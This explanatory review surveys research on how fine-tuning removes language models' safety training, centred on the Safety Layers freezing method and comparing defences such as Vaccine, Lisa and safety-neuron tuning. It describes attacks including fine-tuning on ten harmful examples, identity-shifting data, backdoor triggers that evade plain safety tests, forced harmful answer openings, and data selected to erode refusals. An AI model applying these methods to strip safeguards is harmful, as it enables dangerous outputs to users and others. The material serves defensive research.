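# Yaliang Li's Safety Layers work and research on how fine-tuning erodes model safety

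## How fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text, then train it again to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call the result an aligned model. Many users then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data, such as customer-service dialogues or worked maths problems. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) showed that fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals. A handful of deliberately harmful examples was enough to do this, and ordinary data also weakened the refusals, though less severely, without anyone intending it.

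Researchers have since asked why fine-tuning weakens refusal so easily, and whether protecting part of the model would preserve it. Shen Li, Liuyi Yao, Lan Zhang and Yaliang Li, in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), traced refusal to a few adjacent layers in the middle of the model and proposed freezing them. A layer is one of the processing blocks stacked between input and output. For every token, it computes a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input.

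Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers inside the layers that fix what each layer computes. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set, which is much cheaper. Either way, training raises the probability of the answers in the new dataset. If *s* is the system prompt (the standing instructions), *u* the user's request, *a* the wanted answer and θ the original weights, training looks for the change Δθ that minimises

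−Σ log p(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ)

summed over the examples. Unless the dataset happens to contain refusals, nothing in that sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights were private but which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's paid interface. They used full fine-tuning on Llama. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, they could set only the number of epochs (passes through the data).

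To measure harm, they collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

The first case was an open attack that fine-tuned the models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Training on ten of these pairs cost less than $0.20 and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama, the ten-example run updated the weights five times. The training examples did not overlap with the test instructions, so the models had generalised from ten requests to harmful requests in general.

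In the second case, the training data contained nothing openly objectionable. The researchers wrote ten short dialogues in which the model adopts a new, obedient identity and carries out harmless requests, always starting with the same eager opening. Without the fine-tuning, the same system prompt had no effect on either model's refusals in the test. For the third case, everyday use, the researchers fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular general-purpose instruction datasets, and on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of dialogues about images.

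| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, 1 epoch | not run | 0% → 18.8% |

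The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. In both models, fine-tuning on benign data weakened safety more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for the other categories.

### How far to trust a harm score

Later studies measure safety in other ways, so their results cannot be compared directly. Some researchers count an answer as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase. Others measure the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this share on 440 requests and checked how stable it was. They fine-tuned the same small Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed. After four epochs, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A single run is therefore not enough to show that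 two defences differ by a few percentage points.

A model can stop refusing harmful prompts without starting to give dangerous help. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored 91,090 answers to harmful prompts with both a refusal detector and Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. The two disagreed on roughly one answer in ten. In 92% of those disagreements, the detector found no refusal but Llama Guard rated the answer safe. A paper that reports only one of these scores therefore does not establish the other.

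### Accidents and attacks

A company that accidentally makes a chatbot less safe by fine-tuning it on its own records has the same goal as the defender. It will run a safety test if told to, accept a slower training recipe, and discard a model that turns out to be unsafe. Its data may include a few harmful items by mistake. An attacker chooses data to do damage, and can change it after learning how the defence works.

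Screening the training data can miss harmful examples. In the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17% of the 100 harmful instructions in the open attack, while the GPT-4 judge flagged all 100. Neither flagged any of the ten identity-shifting dialogues. Testing the model after training can also miss the damage. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each contained three extra trigger words, mixed with 100 examples of proper refusal. The model's harmfulness rate was only 4.2% on the plain test, but it rose to 63.3% when the trigger words were added.

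An attacker can weaken a model's safety training without using harmful data. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked the Alpaca examples by how close their hidden states were to those of harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 closest, and the model then gave harmful answers to 39% of one benchmark's prompts, compared with 18.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples and 3.5% before any fine-tuning. They designed the ranking to remove such examples from datasets, but an attacker could use it just as well to select them.

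With open weights, the attacker runs the training as well as choosing the data, and can skip any safeguard built into the training. So a defence's success rate means little unless we know who chose the data and who ran the training.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, which would explain why fine-tuning on ten examples can undo it. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful test instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal once one has begun.

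The method also works in reverse. When the researchers forced the aligned model to start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With ten tokens, the rate was 51.5%. They also compared the aligned and base models' predictions at each token of harmful answers, using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The difference was large over the first few tokens and small after that.

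Their explanation of how this happens is plausible. People who write training examples do not write answers that start to comply and then refuse. Later, when the model learns from ratings of its own answers, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never starts to comply, so training does not penalize what it would write after such a start.

This would explain why fine-tuning erodes safety so quickly. The fine-tuning loss is a sum over tokens, and an aligned model gives a compliant opening to a harmful request very low probability. The loss is therefore highest at the opening, as is the gradient, which determines how the weights change. When a model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

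If the account is right, holding the opening in place should hold the refusals in place. Qi and colleagues tested this by multiplying the push from each token *t* by a weight

w = 2σ(β·Δ), where Δ = log p_aligned − log p_tuned

and σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. The two probabilities are those that the original and the fine-tuned model give to the token in the training answer. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the fine-tuned model comes to favour that token more than the original did. A larger β makes it shrink sooner, and they set β high for the first five tokens and low for the rest. Harmful examples now brought Llama-2 to 4.6% instead of 88.9%. After benign fine-tuning on a dialogue-summary task the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, at almost no cost in the quality of the summaries. On school maths the constraint did cost something: accuracy was 37.4% instead of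 41.7%.

This is good evidence that the opening matters under attack, but weaker evidence that it matters with benign data. Gemma, the second model tested, lost hardly any safety from ordinary fine-tuning on the three benign tasks, so the constraint had little to prevent. The shallowness also does not seem to be a fixed property of language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training on safety examples in stages nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an answer, compared with a standard method.

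### Training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute much of the safety lost in fine-tuning on harmless data to the choice of learning rate (the size of each update), batch size (how many examples the model sees per update) and number of steps over which gradients accumulate before the weights change. After ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 15.96% of harmful prompts, judged by refusal keywords. The best settings they found lowered this to 4.62%, with a slightly better score for usefulness. On Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%.

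To explain this, they borrow the idea of a "safety basin", a region around the original weights within which the model still refuses harmful requests. They argue that large, noisy updates push the model out of this region. When they added random noise to the weights, the model stopped refusing at a noise level where its usefulness had only begun to decline. Models whose weights had moved further also gave more unsafe answers. Averaging the weights over the course of training, which reduces sudden changes, cut the Dolly figure further, to 2.70%.

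Qi and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2023, when a higher learning rate and smaller batches made fine-tuning on Alpaca more damaging to safety. But their main runs on benign data used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2. "Poor" settings here means poor for safety, and a careful user following the manual could easily have chosen them.

Training settings account for much of the safety loss, but not all of it. On the same Dolly data, tuning the settings took Qwen2.5-3B from 63.46% to 13.27% and Phi-3 from 49.04% to 18.27%. These are large improvements, but few providers would accept the remaining rates. The data matter as well. Kim and colleagues found no loss of safety after training on 15,000 examples from a third instruction dataset, ORCA. Fraser and colleagues kept the settings fixed and replaced the original answers in Dolly and Alpaca with answers the model itself had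 generated, which reduced the damage to a small fraction of its former size. The harm evidently comes from updating the weights towards unfamiliar answers, rather than from updating them at all. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also derives theoretical limits on how far one can raise capability without giving up safety, which depend partly on how similar the datasets are.

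The settings explanation belongs to the accident. An attacker with open weights will choose whatever settings do the most damage.

### Newer models

The Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo figures come from models that have long been superseded, but the attack still works on later open models. Lee and colleagues trained six of them, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 100 harmful examples each. Refusal rates fell from above 90% to 6% or less, and Llama Guard rated at least 84% of the answers unsafe. The attack worked even though these runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

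Results on benign data are more mixed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic ones. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful prompts that got unsafe answers from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These runs used the high learning rate that Kim and colleagues warn about. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also dropped from 68.6 to 55.0, so a user who checked the model at all would notice a problem. With LoRA, Llama's unsafe share was only 2.4% after the same 100 examples, but it reached 44.8% after 5,000.

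Fine-tuning on harmless reasoning data can also make some models less safe. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 worked solutions in maths, code and general reasoning. The harmfulness rate rose from 10.0% to 20.3% on the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% on the 7-billion-parameter model. They were looking for models that lost safety but kept their reasoning skill, and did not find this pattern in the 14-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B.

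Laboratory experiments may also overstate how much safety models lose when people fine-tune them in practice. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original. However, one of the eight is the base model, which never had the safety training. Without it, the average loss is about 3 points, and that still includes a version whose makers deliberately removed refusal. The published variants of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss of safety. All these newer models are small by current standards, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest ones are as fragile.

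Fine-tuning appears to remove the refusal but not the knowledge behind it. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to restore refusal after the 100-example runs. In one of their Llama variants, starting each answer with an apology cut the share of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, which is consistent with the first-tokens account. Zhu and colleagues examined the hidden states of the two Qwen models that had lost safety. A simple classifier could still use these states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. A second classifier, which had used them to predict whether the model would refuse, now did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

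## The Safety Layers claim and the freezing method built on it

Qi, Panda and colleagues traced the effect of safety training to the first few tokens of an answer. In the Safety Layers paper, Shen Li and colleagues looked for that effect in part of the model instead. They claim that the middle layers they propose to freeze are mainly responsible for distinguishing malicious questions from normal ones, and that safety training gives those layers this role. Yaliang Li, the last of the four authors, is a researcher at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab.

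They studied four small aligned models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7b-chat from Meta, gemma-2b-it from Google, and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct from Microsoft.

### Where the model starts to tell questions apart

A chat model receives each question inside a template that ends with the same tokens whatever the question was. At the last of these tokens, the model predicts the first word of its answer. Attention in these models runs only from a token to earlier ones, so this last position can draw on the entire question. Because the last token is always the same, its vector before the first layer is also the same. If the vector later differs between a question about baking and one about poisoning someone, the layers in between must have produced the difference.

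Shen Li and colleagues took 100 normal and 100 malicious questions and recorded the hidden state at this last position after every layer. They then drew random pairs, 500 times over, and computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors in each pair, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Two normal questions on different subjects also move apart as the layers process them. Normal-normal pairs therefore serve as the baseline, and the quantity of interest is how much further apart a normal and a malicious question are:

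gap(ℓ) = (1/500) Σ [ ∠(h(n), h(m)) − ∠(h(n), h(n′)) ]

Here h(q) is the hidden state that layer ℓ outputs for question q, n and n′ are normal questions, m is a malicious one, and ∠(x, y) = arccos(x·y / |x||y|) is the angle between vectors x and y. When vectors are nearly parallel, differences in direction are easier to see in angles than in cosines. For example, when the cosine falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the angle grows from about 8 degrees to more than 11.

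In all four models, the two curves run together through the first layers and separate in the middle ones. Microsoft did not release a pre-trained (base) Phi-3, but the researchers found no such gap when they repeated the comparison on the base versions of the two Llamas and gemma. They conclude that safety training creates the layers' ability to separate the two kinds of question.

That conclusion goes slightly further than the comparison supports. An aligned model has been trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation as well as to be safe, and the final template tokens have a role in it that they do not have in the base model. This other training could also contribute to the gap. Moreover, a gap between hidden states shows only that the model represents the two kinds of question differently at that depth. Testing whether that difference causes the model to refuse requires changing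 the layers and observing the effect.

### Finding the edges of the band

The search for the exact layers has three steps. The first is to estimate the range from the curves, starting at the layer where the gap appears and ending at the layer where its growth levels off.

In the second step, the researchers multiply the weights in a range of layers by a constant α close to 1, without any training. Each layer adds its output to a running vector that passes up through the model, so larger weights give a layer more influence on the result. If the chosen layers are responsible for refusals, an α above 1 should make the model more cautious and an α below 1 should make it less safe. Scaling the layers down did weaken the models' safety.

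Counting harmful answers is too coarse a measure to show whether layer 6 belongs to the band of safety layers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 29 malicious queries before any scaling and 9 with layers 7 to 12 scaled by 1.2, which is good evidence that those layers matter. But it also answered 9 with layers 6 to 12 scaled. An aligned model refuses nearly every malicious question to begin with, so scaling can remove very few harmful answers.

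Shen Li and colleagues therefore measured the opposite mistake, over-rejection, in which an aligned model refuses a harmless request because it contains a dangerous-sounding word. An example is "How to kill the process?", a question about computers. They assembled 721 such prompts and counted how many the model refused. This count has room to rise or fall, so adding or removing a single layer can change it measurably.

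The third step uses the count to adjust the range. Write N(i, j) for the number of the 721 prompts refused when layers *i* to *j* are scaled up by a fixed α. Starting from the rough range, the procedure keeps the lower edge *i* in place and adds layers at the top, one at a time. As long as each new layer has to do with safety, N rises. When a layer has little to do with it, N falls, because (on the researchers' explanation) the safety-related weights now make up a smaller share of everything that has been amplified. The peak marks the upper edge:

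j* = the *j* that maximises N(i, j)

With the upper edge fixed, the procedure varies the lower edge in the same way and selects the *i* that maximises N(i, j*). For Llama-3, this put layer 6 inside the band.

| Model | Safety layers | Layers in the band | Layers in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 7 | 32 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 9 | 32 |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 6 | 18 |
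| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 | 5 | 32 |

The bands cover between a sixth and a third of each model. "Middle" is a loose description, because in both Llamas the whole band lies in the first half. Still, the search found a similar kind of region in every model, even though three different companies trained them. The researchers also use attention scores, which show the tokens a layer draws on most, to describe what the layers do across the whole model. In their account, the early layers process the sentence, the safety layers detect malicious intent, and the later layers analyze the meaning in detail. The attention scores are suggestive, but they are weaker evidence than the scaling experiments.

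The significance of the exact edges depends on two assumptions. The first is that the safety-related layers are adjacent. The procedure only tries unbroken ranges, so it would return one even if the relevant layers were scattered. The second is that over-rejection is a fair stand-in for recognising malice. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a process is reacting to the word "kill", and layers that only detect violent vocabulary might score well on this measure. The Llama-3 figures give the second assumption some support, since scaling the band also cut answers to truly malicious queries by two thirds. The fall in N past the peak is harder to interpret. It could reflect dilution, but amplifying more layers also disturbs the model in general, and a disturbed model may stop producing clean refusals.

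In seminar slides also titled *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Gahyun Baek says the paper's limitations include its small, proprietary set of 721 prompts and the small number of models.

### Freezing the band during fine-tuning

If these layers recognise malicious questions, and fine-tuning does its damage by altering them, the remedy is to stop it from altering them. Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning, or SPPFT, does this by setting the updates of the safety layers to zero. For a learning rate η and a training loss L, the weights θ of each layer ℓ change as follows:

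θ(ℓ) ← θ(ℓ) − η ∂L/∂θ(ℓ) if ℓ lies outside the band

θ(ℓ) ← θ(ℓ) if ℓ lies inside it

The frozen layers still compute as before and pass their results upward. Training takes somewhat less computation and memory because weight updates for these layers don't have to be calculated or stored, though the error signal must still pass back through them to reach the layers below. The method needs no safety examples during fine-tuning and adds no term to the loss. The main extra work is finding the band of layers to freeze, which a provider does once per model.

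Shen Li and colleagues put 520 malicious questions to each model and recorded the share it answered, which they call the harmful rate. They compared SPPFT with full fine-tuning on three kinds of data, none containing malicious requests: normal data, data whose answers opened affirmatively, and backdoor data, built to tie a trigger in the prompt to a particular way of responding. The figures below are average increases in the harmful rate from its level before fine-tuning.

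| Fine-tuning data | Rise with SPPFT | Rise with full fine-tuning | Share of the rise prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.51 points | 25.53 points | 86% |
| Answers that open affirmatively | 2.84 points | 58.03 points | 95% |
| Backdoor | 4.42 points | 57.93 points | 92% |

On 520 questions, a rise of 58 points means the model answered about 300 more malicious questions, and a rise of 3 points means about 15 more. The gaps between the two methods are far larger than the variation between random seeds that Fraser and colleagues measured. Performance on the fine-tuning task stayed close to that of full fine-tuning. This matters because freezing the whole model would also preserve its refusals, but would prevent it from learning the task.

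The second row is the most interesting given the first-tokens account, because training on answers that open affirmatively directly targets those tokens. The layers above the band, which turn the hidden state into words, were free to learn the new opening, yet the models still refused malicious questions. This is consistent with the band marking a question as malicious and the later layers acting on the mark. The later layers could then learn to open harmless answers affirmatively and still refuse marked questions. The two accounts are then compatible, because the safety-layers account describes where in the network the model makes the decision and the first-tokens account describes where in the answer that decision appears.

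Zhu and colleagues later found that fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer acted on the distinction. This fits the Safety Layers claim less well. If recognition survives ordinary fine-tuning, it is less obvious why protecting the layers responsible for it should help so much. One possible explanation is that these layers also encode the signal in a form that later layers can use.

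On normal data, the size of freezing's benefit also depends on the baseline. Kim and colleagues avoided much of the safety loss on harmless data just by choosing better training settings, so gentler settings might achieve part of what freezing achieves in the first row. They are unlikely to do the same in the other two rows, where the data themselves push the model towards compliance.

### Malicious data, other defences and other layers

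The researchers also tested mixtures in which a proportion *p* of the training examples was malicious, with *p* set at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. This is a harder case because the loss now directly rewards complying with malicious requests, and every unfrozen layer can learn to do so. SPPFT still left the models with a much lower harmful rate than full fine-tuning did. On these mixtures the researchers also ran Lisa, a defence that keeps returning to safety examples during fine-tuning. Lisa requires safety data in every run, while SPPFT requires the provider to know in advance which layers to freeze.

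Shen Li and colleagues also compared freezing the safety layers with freezing individual neurons. Wei and colleagues had earlier identified neurons, scattered across the model, that appeared to be responsible for safety. Shen Li and colleagues froze a selection of such neurons and trained everything else, but this did not preserve the model's refusals as freezing the safety layers did. They take this as a reason to work with whole layers. A plausible explanation is that when only some of a layer's neurons are frozen, training the others can still change what the layer computes.

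The paper's argument depends most on the comparison with freezing other layers. Freezing any part of a model leaves fewer weights to change, and that alone might preserve some safety. If so, the low harmful rates would not be evidence that this particular band matters. The researchers therefore froze layers outside the band instead, and the models lost much more of their safety. This supports the claim that the location of the frozen layers matters, at least for the models and datasets tested.

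### Who the method protects against

SPPFT assumes that the provider runs the fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that the customer only uploads data. The provider filters the uploads, so a dataset made up mostly of malicious requests should not get through. For this reason, the mixtures contain at most 20% malicious data. SPPFT also assumes that the attacker does not know which layers are frozen.

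The last assumption is reasonable for a model whose weights are private, since the search for the band requires access to them. It is weaker when a provider offers fine-tuning of a model whose weights are public. Anyone can run the search on Llama-3, and its band has already been published. An attacker who knows the band could look for training data that get around the frozen layers by training later layers to ignore their output. Baek also notes the absence of tests against strong and varied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Freezing adds no protection against jailbreaks, because it leaves the original model's weaknesses to them unchanged.

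The method suits the accidental case much better, since nobody is trying to get around the frozen layers. In the abstract of the first version, posted as *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) described the danger as fine-tuning on normal data or non-malicious backdoor data, which is close to this case. The conference version refers more broadly to fine-tuning attacks.

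### From text to images

The same four researchers, joined by Wujia Niu, later applied the idea to models that take images as well as text. Developers usually build such a model by attaching an image encoder to an aligned language model, but the safety training often doesn't extend to images. The model may refuse a harmful request made entirely in words, yet answer when shown a picture of an injured body and asked, in harmless wording, how to bring this about. In *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked whether the safety layers were failing to respond to the picture.

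They repeated the pair comparison on LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision, with 100 pairs of each kind. For text-only questions, the normal-normal and normal-malicious curves separated at around layer 9, were furthest apart near layer 20, and then drew closer. When the harm was in the image, the curves showed no significant separation over the same layers. So the layers that respond to malicious text respond very little to malicious images.

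Their remedy leaves all the weights alone and adds something to the input. A security tensor is a block of numbers that training adjusts and that the model then receives with every query. The textual version is a string of 100 to 300 artificial tokens inserted between the image and the question. The visual version is a faint pattern added to the image after resizing. Training used 1,000 queries:

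- 400 paired a harmful image with a refusal.
- 400 paired a harmless image with a question worded much like those in the first group, and the target was the model's own original answer.
- 200 were ordinary harmless queries, also with the original answers as targets.

The second group keeps the tensors from learning to trigger refusals based on a query's wording, regardless of the picture. Without it, they evidently learned to do this, because they made LLaMA-3.2 refuse more than 90% of the harmless queries worded like the harmful ones.

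With the full training set, the share of harmful image queries that LLaMA-3.2 refused rose from 24.8% to 84.2% with the visual tensor and to 81.9% with the textual one. The textual tensor had little effect on the model's other behaviour. Wrong refusals of harmless queries rose from 0.25% to 0.5%, and the score on MM-Vet, a test of general skill with images, fell from 51.3 to 50.7. With the visual tensor, the model wrongly refused 7.75% of harmless queries. AdaShield, an existing defence that adds a written warning to the prompt, raised refusals of harmful queries to 75.6% but made the model refuse 37% of the harmless ones. The training images covered four categories, including guns and gore, but the tensors also led the model to refuse harmful queries in categories outside the training set, such as privacy violations.

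To see whether the tensors worked through the safety layers, Li and colleagues compared each query's hidden states with and without the tensor. The tensor changed the hidden states of harmful queries much more than those of harmless ones, and the difference grew over roughly layers 9 to 20, the same range as for malicious text. They interpreted this as the tensor activating the text model's own safety mechanism. The matching location supports that interpretation. The difference itself is less informative, because the tensor was trained to change the answers to harmful queries and leave the others alone, so some difference had to appear somewhere.

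Refusals of harmful image queries also rose in the other two models, from 19% to about 65% in Qwen-VL-Chat and from 8% to about 50% in LLaVA-1.5. The gains were largest in LLaMA-3.2, whose language model the researchers regard as the safest of the three, and smallest in LLaVA-1.5, whose language model they regard as the least safe. This order is consistent with the tensors relying on an existing mechanism, though three models are weak evidence of a trend. The layer analysis covers only LLaMA-3.2, and the researchers identified its band of twelve layers from the curves alone, without the scaling step that the earlier work used to set the edges.

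## Other ways to keep a model safe through fine-tuning

SPPFT acts during fine-tuning and depends on knowing which layers to protect. Other defences act before or after fine-tuning, and some work without knowing which part of the model to protect. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for attacks that alter a model's weights, divides defences into those that strengthen a model before fine-tuning, those that change the fine-tuning, and those that repair the model afterwards. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, classes layer freezing as a defence that acts during fine-tuning.

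Timing affects what a defence costs and who can use it. Strengthening a model in advance is a one-time expense for the provider, as *Antibody* (2026) points out, while the other kinds of defence add an expense to every customer's fine-tuning job. Some defences work only with certain training settings, but a provider can still repair the model if they fail. When a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it without those safeguards, so the only remaining option is to strengthen it in advance.

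### Training the model to withstand disturbance

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, began with an observation about hidden states. They fine-tuned an aligned model on mixtures of harmless and harmful data, then gave it the examples from its original safety training. The more harmful data the mixture contained, the further the hidden states for those examples had moved. They concluded that this drift probably breaks the refusals, and proposed training the model beforehand to give safe answers despite it:

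min over *w* of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σ L(f(x; *w*, ε), y)

Here *x* is a malicious question, *y* a safe answer, *w* the weights and L the training loss. The disturbance ε consists of one vector per layer, which the method adds to that layer's output. The inner maximum finds the disturbance of total size at most ρ that most increases the loss on the safe answers. The outer minimum finds weights with which the model still gives those answers despite the disturbance.

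Solving the inner problem exactly would be too expensive, so Huang and colleagues treat the loss as approximately linear in ε. The worst disturbance then points along the gradient:

ε(ℓ) = ρ g(ℓ) / ‖(g(1), …, g(L))‖

where g(ℓ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer ℓ, and L in the denominator is the number of layers. Each training step makes one pass to compute the disturbance and another to update the weights with the disturbance in place, which roughly doubles the training time. The provider needs safety examples but no knowledge of the user's data.

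In the 2024 tests, the researchers aligned a base Llama-2 7B and then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 examples of which up to 20% were harmful. Their harmful score is the share of answers to unseen malicious questions that a moderation model flags. Averaged over five mixtures, the score was 46.4% with Vaccine and 53.2% with ordinary safety training, while accuracy on the task was one point lower with Vaccine. Vaccine reduced the harmful score by 9.8 points when 5% of the data were harmful, but by only 3.4 points at 20%.

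These scores are high partly because the model wasn't very safe to start with. The Vaccine model scored 43.8% before any user fine-tuning and stayed at about that level when 5% or less of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Vaccine therefore prevented nearly all further damage, but the model had little safety to lose. The result may not carry over to a model like Llama-2-7b-Chat, which refuses almost all harmful requests before fine-tuning.

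More recent evidence is less favourable to strengthening a model in advance. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) compared several such defences with its own method on LLaMA3-8B and found them substantially worse on both safety and task accuracy. It attributes the gap partly to overfitting, since these defences prepare a model for the provider's harmful examples, which may differ from users' harmful examples. That explanation fits methods such as TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning, better than it fits Vaccine, which trains only on safe answers.

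Vaccine perturbs every layer, so it requires no assumption about which layers matter for safety. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) perturbs only selected layers, mainly to save memory.

### Returning to safety data during fine-tuning

The same group then turned to the fine-tuning itself. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between two kinds of training: some steps on safety examples, then some on the user's data. If the provider spends only a few steps on safety, each phase pulls the weights far from where the other left them. Lisa therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the last switching point. With *f* as the loss on safety data and *h* as the loss on user data, round *t* solves

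w̃(t+1) = argmin *f*(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w(t)‖²

w(t+1) = argmin *h*(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃(t+1)‖²

In these formulas, ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The default schedule has 100 steps on safety data for every 900 on user data.

Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately, again with Llama-2 7B on film reviews. This time they used 5,000 examples and between 0% and 30% harmful data.

| Method | Average harmful score | Task accuracy |
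|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation without the penalty | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Penalty without safety data | 32.5% | 87.0% |
| Lisa (both) | 39.6% | 94.8% |
| Vaccine beforehand, then Lisa | 32.9% | 94.0% |

Alternation alone achieved very little. The penalty alone gave the lowest harmful score because it held the weights close to the aligned starting point, but the model then learned the task less well. This agrees with the "safety basin" explanation Kim and colleagues later gave for the effect of training settings. Safety data let the model move further from its starting point and learn the task while keeping part of the protection. Vaccine and Lisa also worked better together than either alone.

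Lisa's effect on accuracy depends on the task. On school maths, it lowered Llama-2's harmful score from 52.3% to 36.8%, but accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9%. The film-review experiment also provides little evidence about accidental damage, because with no harmful data in the mixture, the harmful score was 34.9% with Lisa and 34.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

*LSSF* (2026), another defence, still uses Lisa as a baseline, with the same schedule and penalty strength. Unlike Lisa, it assumes a safety subspace.

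### Safety neurons

Some researchers look for safety in units much smaller than layers. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored every weight in Llama-2 chat models by

I(W) = average of |W · ∂L/∂W|

which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. They computed the score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. Weights that matter for refusal often matter for everything else too, so they kept those that ranked high on the refusals and removed from that set any that ranked high on the ordinary instructions.

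This left about 3% of the weights. Setting them to zero raised the share of harmful prompts the model failed to refuse from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 0.50, down from 0.58. The model's existing refusals therefore depended on those weights.

Freezing was much less successful. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on Alpaca examples while holding the highest-ranked safety weights fixed. After ten examples, the model failed to refuse 53% of harmful prompts with nothing frozen and 23% with two thirds of all weights frozen. After 100 examples, the figures were 94% and 89%, so freezing made almost no difference by this measure, which relies on refusal phrases. They attribute this to fine-tuning creating new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

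Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. Wei and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single weight, but Zhao and Zhang's team use it to mean a whole row or column of a weight matrix. They switched off each neuron and counted it as a safety neuron if the layer's output changed by more than a threshold for every harmful query in their set. These neurons made up less than 1% of the parameters. Switching them off raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average harmful score from 4.2 to 87.2, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it only to 6.0.

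SN-Tune trains only the safety neurons, using 50 examples of refusal. It lowered Llama-3-8B's harmful score from 65.5 to 2.0, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, with no loss on general tests. These scores come from the model before any user fine-tunes it, so they don't show that the added safety will last.

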